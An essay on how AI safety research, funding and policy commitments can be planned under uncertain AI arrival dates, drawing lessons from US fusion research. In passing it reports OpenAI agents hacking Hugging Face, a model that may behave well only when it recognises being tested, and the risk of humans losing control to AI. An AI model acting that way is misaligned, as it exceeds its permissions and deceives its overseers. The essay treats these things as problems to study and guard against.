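A single researcher changes the total effort very little, so he or she can take the option with the highest expected value and ignore the other scenarios. Which option that is depends heavily on the person, as Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026. He compared a new graduate with a senior government official. The official can influence policy next month, whereas the graduate may do more good by training for several years. The two could share a forecast and still be right to prepare for different dates.

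Each kind of work becomes less valuable as more people do it. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success, a field starting from scratch should divide its effort in proportion to the probabilities of early and late arrival. If those are 35% and 50%, the early case should get 41% of the effort and the late case 59%. If 80% of researchers were already working on the early case, the next researcher would do almost six times as much good on the late case. If only 20% were, the next researcher would do almost three times as much good on the early case.

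But this calculation leaves out future researchers. If AI arrives in 2045, people now at school can do much of the preparation, while only people already working can prepare for arrival in 2028. Today's researchers should therefore leave preparation for late arrival to their successors, except for work that can't wait, such as founding a field whose graduates will be needed in the 2030s.

If a third of what research could achieve in the late case depends on slow work that has to start now, then the field should weight the late case at a third of its probability when dividing today's effort.

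| Forecast | Early | Late | Share of today's effort for slow work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 10% | 80% | 73% |
| The invented funder | 35% | 50% | 32% |
| Highest November forecast, assuming 25% for late arrival | 65% | 25% | 11% |

The one-third figure is invented, and the shares would change if research had extra leverage in either case. In the table, the share for slow work varies greatly with the forecast but never reaches zero. Even a field that accepted the most aggressive forecast should keep about a tenth of its people on slow work. A field without a settled forecast might start near the middle row, with roughly two-thirds of its effort on work that will be useful within three years.

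### The tokamak as a warning

American fusion managers faced a similar choice when they narrowed their programme to the tokamak. By 1995 all the alternatives combined received about 4% of the budget. If every design had offered the same reward and each doubling of effort had added the same chance of success, that split would have suited managers who were 96% sure of the tokamak. Many of the programme's scientists were far less sure. The comparable mistake in AI safety would be to work only on methods for today's language models and have nothing ready if a different kind of AI replaced them.

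The warning applies mainly to late arrival. AI that arrives by 2029 will very probably use something close to present methods, so alternatives would add little in that case. Fusion also had no deadline, so the Americans still had time to convert their programme when the Soviet tokamak succeeded. Safety researchers who backed the wrong method might have no time to switch.

Fusion designs were also alternatives to one another, since a power plant needs only one that works, but many safety methods work better together. DeepMind's plan, for example, combines training that aims to give a model the right goals with monitoring in case the training fails. Dropping one can therefore weaken the protection the others give, even when the favoured method works as hoped.

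Neglected work is easier to preserve in alignment theory than in fusion. Livermore's expensive mirror machine was of little use once the government had closed it. A few people who understand a neglected theory of alignment can preserve it by writing a clear account of their findings, which AI researchers might later take up.

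## What keeps safety research useful and funded if the date passes or never comes?

Magnetic fusion shrank in the United States after 1980 while laser fusion kept expanding, although both had missed their dates and neither was close to a power plant. The main difference was their source of funding. Dean recounts that the Department of Energy's defence programmes funded the lasers, which gained a series of new facilities leading up to the National Ignition Facility. Congress's 1996 cuts to magnetic fusion did not affect that funding. Safety researchers may need a similar second funder if their date passes, but laser fusion also shows that relying on one can have drawbacks.

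### Laser fusion's other customer

When a laser crushes a fuel capsule, it briefly creates conditions like those inside an exploding hydrogen bomb. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so its weapons scientists use these experiments to check their models of how warheads behave. They need them whether or not anyone ever builds a fusion power plant.

This second purpose mattered most when the laser failed at its main task. The facility missed its ignition deadline in September 2012. For the following year, its managers planned to use half of its shots for weapons-related science and only 40% for ignition. Unlike Livermore's mirror machine, which had no second purpose and never ran, the laser stayed open and reached breakeven in 2022.

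At Livermore alone, the weapons programme now spends more than half as much on laser fusion as the government spends on its whole civilian fusion programme. The Livermore figures come from Tri-Valley CAREs' *LLNL FY 2027 Laboratory Tables* (2026), and the civilian figures come from the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Fiscal year | Laser fusion at Livermore | Civilian fusion programme | Livermore relative to civilian |
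|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $433 million | $790 million | 55% |
| 2026 | $518 million | $806 million | 64% |
| 2027 (requested) | $579 million | $755 million | 77% |

The 2027 budget request for Livermore includes $84 million for an upgrade that would raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade* (2026) justifies the project as necessary for assessing and modernising nuclear warheads and does not mention power plants.

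### What the weapons money left undone

The choice of laser was the first setback for the energy goal. In 1979, according to the General Accounting Office, the programme was concentrating on glass lasers because they offered the quickest route to breakeven. Most researchers did not expect to use them in a power plant. Heat built up in the glass, so the lasers could fire only about once an hour, far too slowly for a plant. Officials did have a reason unrelated to weapons, which was to learn early whether high gain was possible before spending heavily on anything else.

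Secrecy was another drawback. The government classified much of the work on fuel pellets because it could help someone design a bomb, so scientists without a security clearance could not fully discuss it. Countries that freely exchanged results on magnetic fusion were reluctant to share results on laser fusion.

Civilian research also had no budget of its own. Two House committees wanted to spend $8.8 million on civilian uses of laser fusion in fiscal year 1979. The Senate Appropriations Committee refused, saying that the programme could turn to energy once scientists had shown that laser fusion worked. The auditors agreed, because an estimated 85 to 90% of the research served both military and civilian purposes. Their view was sensible at the time, but the remaining research included engineering that only a power plant needs, and nobody outside a civilian programme had a reason to pay for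 it.

In 1998, leaders of the laser programme proposed building on the defence investment. They asked for $35–40 million a year until 2002 to develop fast-firing lasers and cheap fuel pellets, then about $80 million a year. A $2 billion test facility and a $3 billion demonstration plant would follow, with decisions due in about 2011 and 2023. Dean records that they never received the money.

In *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013), the National Research Council found that the weapons agency had no energy mission and that the country had no coordinated programme for laser fusion power. It advised starting one once ignition was achieved, much as the Senate committee had more than thirty years earlier. Steven Koonin, the former official who had requested the study, wanted to bring the energy research together immediately, according to Physics Today's *Inertial fusion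 energy gets a nod*.

Laser fusion reached ignition in 2022, and the Department of Energy now supports research hubs for turning it into a power source. But experts cited by the Congressional Research Service in 2026 still listed efficient lasers, rapid firing and precisely made fuel pellets among the unsolved problems, as the auditors had in 1979. The weapons money probably brought ignition sooner than an energy budget would have, but it did much less to develop the parts that only a power plant needs.

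### Spin-offs are a weaker defence

Fusion researchers have also defended their budgets by pointing to inventions that others use. *Applications of Fusion Energy Sciences Research* (Wendt, Callis and colleagues, 2015) lists many of these in response to a request from Congress. A method for switching magnets in sequence led to the electromagnetic catapults that launch aircraft from the newest US carriers. Plasma research contributed to chip manufacturing, and plasma coatings made jet engines safer and more efficient. Many people trained in fusion took their skills to other industries.

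Wendt and colleagues call the economic benefit "unquestionably large", but they admit that most of the data were 10 to 15 years old and that fusion's contribution is hard to separate from those of other fields and funders. The list also doesn't show what would have happened without fusion research. Chipmakers, for instance, had their own reasons to study plasmas.

Even a valuable spin-off gives its users little reason to pay for more of the original research. The Navy doesn't need another tokamak to keep using the aircraft launcher that drew on fusion research, whereas weapons scientists want the next fusion laser. Researchers who want to stay funded after a missed date should therefore look for someone who needs their future results.

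AI safety research has already produced one very large spin-off. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, partly as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used this kind of training to make ChatGPT helpful. ChatGPT's success drew money and talent into AI, so the spin-off may have brought the deadline closer.

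### Which safety research has a use today?

Much safety research is also in demand today, because companies and governments have to deal with the AI systems they already use. The table shows roughly which research this applies to.

| Work | Use in present systems | What present users have little reason to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Deciding whether a model is fit to release | Tests for abilities that no model has yet |
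| Reliability | Fewer mistakes in products | Mistakes that no human could detect |
| Interpretability | Finding out why a model misbehaves | Proof that a model has no hidden aims |
| Security and control | Stopping theft, break-ins and rogue agents | Containing AI far more capable than its guards |
| Theory of aligning superhuman AI | Little so far | Most of it |

The first four kinds of work would keep some value even if transformative AI never arrived, but the last would have almost none.

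Control research has quickly moved towards practical use. It studies how to limit the damage an AI system could do if it worked against its owners, which until recently was a hypothetical problem. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over several days. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, one of the pioneers of control research. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt then helped conduct an independent investigation.

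Interpretability has already been useful too. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers checked whether the model behaved well only because it recognised it was being tested. When they suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, the model behaved worse in some tests.

AI safety research also receives defence money. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation jointly fund university work on interpretability, control and robustness through one-year awards of about $1.5 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Sarma and colleagues want government and philanthropic funders to support lasting organisations that test AI from outside the companies that build it. Tests go out of date quickly, so whoever relies on them has to keep paying for new ones.

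### Resilience and drift

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most preparation for AI should be useful whatever the timeline. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adapt slowly. They want governments to aim for resilience, the ability to limit harm from any source and recover from it. Their proposals include technical expertise in government, reporting of AI incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

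They prefer this to keeping powerful models in a few hands. They think that restriction would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and could fail completely after a single leak. They also place many defences outside the model. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and it works the same way in 2027 as in 2045.

However, resilience only helps a society that still has a chance to recover. A society can repair its banks after a wave of AI fraud, but it could not correct its mistakes after an AI system had taken control. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such a takeover as by far the most speculative danger they discuss, and they warn that drastic measures against it would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. People who think the danger is real will want most of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose, plus research that the two would not prioritise.

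That extra research could drift as laser fusion research did. A company whose customers complain about wrong answers will pay for more accurate ones, and it can measure success because people can check the answers. It has less reason to work on supervising AI whose answers nobody can check. Secrecy can also return. Companies may share evidence with a safety group only if they can keep it out of the published report, and Anthropic kept out much of what METR found most informative.

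The Hugging Face hack weakens the objection somewhat. As models become more capable, today's faults look more like the ones safety researchers feared, so customers will pay for work on more of the problem. But they may start paying for work on the last part too late. In fusion, energy research was promised funding once the physics worked, which took more than forty years. A safety group funded by contracts could instead set aside a fixed share of its income, starting with the first contract, for research on questions no client is asking.

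### What does a missed year cost?

A second customer helps when a date passes, but people may still stop listening to those who named the date. Ord warns that most listeners treat a named year as a deadline after which they can start complaining. If the year passes without the predicted event, they may dismiss both the forecaster and the wider community. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

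One reader of Ord's essay asked why the authors had chosen 2027 for that title when Kokotajlo and Lifland both had later medians by the time it came out. The reader feared that if 2027 passed without incident, the public would conclude that people like them are always wrong and ignore the rest of their argument. A co-author replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that changing the year in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. They also saw nothing misleading about naming the most likely year, as long as the authors were open about it.

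Another reader pointed out that a step-by-step story naturally places events too early. The steps in a plan may add up to four months even though its author expects the project to take six, because nobody can write unexpected delays into the plan. A scenario can therefore be written honestly and still move too fast. But most people remember the title, which has no room for this explanation. The date in the title may yet prove right, as several of the authors' forecasts moved back towards 2027 in November 2026.

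Research on false alarms gives mixed evidence about how much a missed forecast would reduce trust. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. The residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

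The second result may not reassure AI forecasters, because people easily lose count of tornado warnings but are unlikely to forget a year in the title of a famous scenario. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a more useful experiment, in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. They followed the advice more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

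### A year, a range, a distribution or a condition

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 shows how much the form of a statement matters. It is a forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the table states it in several forms.

| Form | Statement | Chance that the last date passes first | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2028 | 73% | Sounds like a firm prediction |
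| Median year | 2030 | 50% | Hides the early and late cases |
| 80% range | 2027 to some time after 2050 | 10% | Sounds like no forecast at all |
| Distribution | 28% in this presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, 24% later | No last date | Too much for a headline |

Even if Kokotajlo's probabilities were perfect, anyone who repeated only "2028" would probably look wrong. The version by presidential terms seems most useful for governments because it shows which administration might have to act. For a general audience, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That statement would still be true if 2030 passed without an arrival.

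A conditional forecast also states what its date depends on. Sarma and colleagues think officials neglect forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their own decisions would change that chance. They recommend asking how the date would change under different policies or levels of investment. A hypothetical forecast might give even odds by 2031 if spending on AI keeps growing, and by 2040 if it stalls. The 1976 fusion planners made conditional forecasts, but people who repeated them mostly dropped the condition, so the condition should go in the same sentence as the date.

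Forecasts with wide date ranges have their own credibility problem, since almost nothing in the next few years can refute them. Forecasters can compensate by also predicting nearer events that anyone can check, then publishing their errors, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did when they graded their scenario's predictions for 2025.

### Who pays for safety research in 2026?

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has roughly tripled in a year. More than half of it comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The table uses Manifund's estimates from 1 November 2026, which are rough, count some money twice, and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

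| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | $138 million |
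| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

Economists measure concentration by squaring each funder's share of the total and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration. By this measure, the field went from the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 to 3.0 in 2026.

The true number is lower, because the funders are not independent. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million, almost half, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, and much of the new philanthropy the field hopes for would come from people with shares in AI companies. If AI progress stalled, those shares would probably fall just as the forecast dates passed and critics called the danger exaggerated. Magnetic fusion lost funding in a similar way, when cheap oil and tight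 budgets coincided with missed dates.

Dependence on one large funder carries everyday risks too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from within Coefficient Giving, explains that the organisation had to close an open call for proposals because its staff were needed to seek out new projects. Smaller funders have been unreliable substitutes. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have appeared. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one grant days after announcing it because the fund objected to the recipient's public statements.

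Some organisations rely on several funders to reduce the risk of losing any one of them. The safety laboratory FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and several others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). By contrast, Resolution, a new group that aims to automate alignment research, is starting with Coefficient as its only funder and plans to seek others once it has results, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

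### Long grants, reserves and endowments

Long grants protect a group from a single bad year, but only if the funder keeps paying. Congress authorised twenty years of fusion development in 1980 and then didn't supply the money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes more than $70 million for Redwood over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, about a third of the $68 million, which looks like the first of three yearly payments. If so, the other two-thirds still depends on Coefficient.

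A reserve is safer because the group already holds the cash, but if AI arrives early, the group may never spend it. Coefficient Giving also argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. This is partly why it is giving faster. One of its teams is planning for AI to arrive within a few years, while the others plan for a range of dates.

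A simple model shows when saving is worthwhile. Suppose a saved dollar is worthless if AI arrives early. Otherwise it does as much good as a dollar spent today, unless funding collapses, in which case it does *v* times as much. If *q* is the chance of a collapse when AI does not arrive early, then

value of a saved dollar ÷ value of a dollar spent now = (1 − P(early)) × (1 + *q*(*v* − 1)).

The table shows how large *v* must be for saving to break even when the chance of a collapse is 30%, which is an invented figure.

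| Chance of early arrival | Value of a dollar after a collapse, to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% (Ord) | 1.4 times today's |
| 35% (the invented funder) | 2.8 times |
| 65% (highest November forecast) | 7.2 times |

The first two figures are plausible because a small reserve could keep together a team that took years to build, just as a modest sum might have kept Princeton's tokamak running. The third is plausible only for a few things that nobody could replace later. If money spent now is also worth more in normal times, as Coefficient believes, all three thresholds rise.

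The first dollars saved do the most good, so most groups should probably save only about a year's costs. To spend $10 million a year indefinitely at a 4% return after inflation, an institute would need a $250 million endowment, well over Resolution's entire grant. If AI arrived after three years, the institute would have spent $30 million on safety and still have the $250 million.

Funders can reduce this waste by letting a group spend its reserve at once if arrival looks close. The group can buy computing power much faster than it can train researchers, and AI systems can now do some of the research. But AI companies would be competing for the same computers then, so a group that plans to rely on those computers should negotiate access in advance.

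## How can a policy commitment work whether AI comes early, late or never?

A safety group can divide its money among several possible AI arrival dates, but a government or company making a promise must decide when that promise takes effect. A calendar-based commitment takes effect on a fixed date. The 1980 fusion Act, for example, set 2000 as the date for a demonstration plant but provided no money. A trigger-based commitment takes effect when a stated event or measurement occurs, and a standing duty applies at all times.

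### One promise in three forms

Suppose a government wants outside experts to test the most capable AI models before companies release them. The table shows three ways to write that rule and what each would do if transformative AI arrived in 2028, in 2045 or never.

| Rule | Early (2028) | Late (2045) | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar: companies must have new models tested from 1 January 2030 | Starts two years too late | In force for 15 years by then | Companies pay for tests from 2030, perhaps for little benefit |
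| Trigger: companies must have new models tested once any model can finish software projects of several weeks without help | Works if someone notices in time and testers are ready | Works if the threshold still picks out dangerous models | Costs little, and may never start |
| Standing duty: companies must have every new model tested, starting now | In force, with whatever testers exist | In force, but perhaps as a routine that every model passes | Companies keep paying, perhaps for little benefit |

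The dated rule fails if AI arrives before 2030. The chance of that is about 10% in Ord's forecast and 65% or more in the highest November forecast. Moving the date to 2027 would nearly remove this risk, but the rule would then be a standing duty with a few months' notice.

A trigger avoids guessing the year, but it needs enough warning:

time to notice the trigger + time to prepare < time from the trigger to the danger.

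The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, AI would take about 18 months to get from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at virtually every cognitive task. METR needed 11 weeks to study how much AI was speeding up a single company. If the first milestone triggered a policy commitment and a government took three months to confirm that it had been reached, 15 months would be left to design tests and train testers. A trigger that nobody can measure is worse, because companies can dispute whether it has been met until it is too late to prepare.

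Standing duties tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every steam-powered road vehicle with a red flag. Parliament later relaxed the rule, but until 1896 the first motor cars needed someone walking in front. A duty to test AI models could likewise keep testers checking for the dangers of 2026 long after companies had dealt with them, while newer dangers went untested.

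### What a durable promise needs

A rule that must work in all three cases needs more than a start date. The table shows the other parts of the testing rule, with invented numbers.

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Measurable threshold | A model finishes half of 40 secret software projects, each of which would take a skilled engineer about three weeks |
| Named judge | A government testing agency with access to unreleased models |
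| Money already provided | Companies pay three years of the agency's costs in advance |
| Review date | The agency replaces the projects every year, and legislators review the rule every three years |
| Rule for failed measurement | After 90 days without a clear result, everyone treats the threshold as crossed |

This version combines all three forms: a standing agency from the start, a trigger that makes the agency's tests compulsory, and set dates when people must ask whether the rule still makes sense.

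The threshold is the hardest part to write. Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest two triggers for revising plans that assume late arrival: AI completing software projects of several weeks alone, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. People could already disagree about whether either has happened. Redwood Research found that AI could often complete very large software projects when the results were easy to check, but most projects' results are not. OpenAI's figure of three days of agent work for every day of human work would put AI's share at 75%. Yet OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and neither model that Epoch AI tested could match a human on a whole project. A usable trigger therefore has to specify whether it counts hours, tasks or projects.

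Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. They think people can't specify the right threshold or response far in advance. That is a good argument against an automatic ban but a weaker one against an automatic test or hearing, which does little harm if the trigger fires by mistake. Without some automatic step, policymakers may keep ignoring the indicators.

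Some legislators and companies prefer to base rules on computing power, because a company knows how much it used. Anthropic's proposed federal law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). But this kind of threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would then take about 4 × 10²² in 2031, and the law would no longer cover it. Paz (2025) points out in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies also adapt to whatever categories a regulator chooses. Both problems are reasons to set a review date, especially if AI arrives late.

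The judge must be independent, but also needs access to evidence of how far AI has automated the companies' research. The companies hold most of this evidence, and Sarma and colleagues note that each may be reluctant to be the only one sharing it, for fear of helping competitors or inviting regulation.

An evaluator needs money for staff, because without them it may never reach a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate each model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and an evaluation takes one team 60 days. Two teams could evaluate about 12 of the 20 models in a year, and companies could release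 the other eight without a completed evaluation.

Under the opposite default, a model can't be released until its tests are finished. An official who wanted to stop AI development could then do so just by working slowly. But this default also gives companies a reason to lobby for the agency's budget, whereas they gain from an underfunded agency if unfinished tests let a model through.

### Company thresholds and Anthropic's retreat

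The leading AI companies already have trigger-based policies. Mengesha describes how Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical ratings and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels tie stricter safeguards to what a model can do. If tests suggest that a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, the company has to protect it better or withhold it. The policies also specify who inside the company decides and which documents the decision requires. None of the policies depends on a date, so on paper they all work whether AI comes early, late or never.

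Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tested whether such a promise would hold. In 2023 the company committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

One reason Anthropic gave was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic helped run a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It also argued that governments had been slow to act and that no company could achieve the strongest security measures alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would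 not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign of how prepared the world was. Painter worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that prompts alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision.

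The tests were ambiguous, but a promise can include a rule for ambiguous results. Anthropic used one in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Unlike those safeguards, a pause would have made the company fall behind its competitors, so competition probably explains the retreat better than ambiguous tests do. If so, the 2023 promise resembles the fusion forecasts that depended on funding, because it held only on a condition that few people remembered. Anthropic had stated part of that condition. Mengesha notes that the company allowed itself weaker safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them.

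Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to gain time for security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

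So a company can pause without having promised to, and if AI arrives early, those six weeks may do more good than the old policy did. But a commitment is useful to other people mainly because they can prepare for it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have planned on the pause, and Anthropic can end it as freely as it began it.

### Dates in Brussels and Washington

The European Union's AI Act mostly ties its duties to dates. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, more than five years later. According to Amodei in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the software at leading AI companies.

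The duties did not start on the planned date because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the date with a trigger. The duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. This was sensible, because the trigger allowed for late standards and the final date meant that delaying the standards could not postpone the duties indefinitely. Companies complained that they could not plan around a start date that might come at six months' notice. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states dropped the trigger and kept the final date. High-risk AI built into products such as machinery has until August 2028, a year later than before.

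The deadline was pushed back by 16 months in the first case and 12 in the second. If AI arrives late, the delay hardly matters, but if it arrives in 2027, the high-risk rules will take effect just afterwards.

The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are better suited to uncertain timelines. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if it trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. It must also test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act sets a measurable threshold, names the Commission as judge, and lets it change the threshold without a new law. A developer may also argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold. The rules would already be in force if AI arrived in 2028, though the Commission's staff would have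 had little practice enforcing them.

American commitments have much shorter deadlines. Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

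A deadline three months after signing suits early arrival far better than one five years after a proposal. It also lets outsiders check on New Year's Day whether the commitment was met. But commitments that depend on one president's support are a poor way to prepare for AI that arrives in 2045. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no legal penalty, and a new president may not support it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

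### A wait after each new model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would rely less on dates. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. It would also slow the most advanced development and limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. Amodei still considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable.

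The limit on self-improvement would require a company that has trained a much stronger model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier", and this could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The law would require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

The trigger here is the end of a training run, which a company can hardly fail to notice. The rule also adjusts itself to the speed of progress. Even if training took no time at all, a wait before each generation could help build the next would cap the number of generations a year:

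| Wait | Most generations per year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

If AI arrives late and companies train one much stronger model a year, a 14-day wait barely slows them down. If AI never arrives because progress stops, the rule stops applying. The wait slows companies down much only when AI starts to build its successors within weeks, which is the case the rule is meant for.

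Fourteen days is probably too short to learn much, though. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic would have fitted within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one, although METR was examining the company's research, not clearing a model for use. A fixed wait also ends even if someone has found a problem, unless the law extends it after a bad test result. And a company could try to avoid the wait by making a series of small upgrades, none of which counts as advancing the frontier by itself.

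At present Anthropic decides what counts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked in September whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Anthropic had already partly accepted this point in its June framework, which proposed that developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on test results (Anthropic, 2026).

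Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed every rule. Liability is a standing duty that stays up to date, because courts can judge what care was reasonable in 2045 by what was known in 2045. But courts act only after the harm, and they could offer no remedy if AI took control from humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both proposals and agrees that liability isn't enough on its own.

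### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

Politicians who want to slow AI usually promise to keep the danger low and the delay short enough that rivals stay behind. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it works the same way whether that period starts in 2027 or 2045. As in Gan's other model, a company has to divide its computing power between safety and other uses. The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months the period lasts at full speed and a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI in that time.

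The regulator caps the combined risk from three companies at about 5% a month. It also promises that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The whole period can therefore last at most 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. If they had all the computing power, and were as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job 17.2 months. Call that productivity 1. Lower productivity stretches the work in proportion, so the regulator can keep both promises only if

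17.2 ÷ productivity ≤ 30, which means productivity ≥ 0.57.

No rule can keep both promises if productivity is below 0.57, and even that limit is optimistic because it leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan finds a policy that works down to a productivity of 0.69. The company spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year, so the company needs only an eighth of it to keep to that path, compared with half before. Almost all the rest goes to safety.

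| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it promise both? | Cheapest known cost to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | Not applicable |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% of the value of AI services |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

In both workable cases, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 8% if productivity is at the lowest value allowed for. Customers would get no service for the first 30 months, which makes the 13% less modest than it sounds. A real company would be unlikely to survive that without public money.

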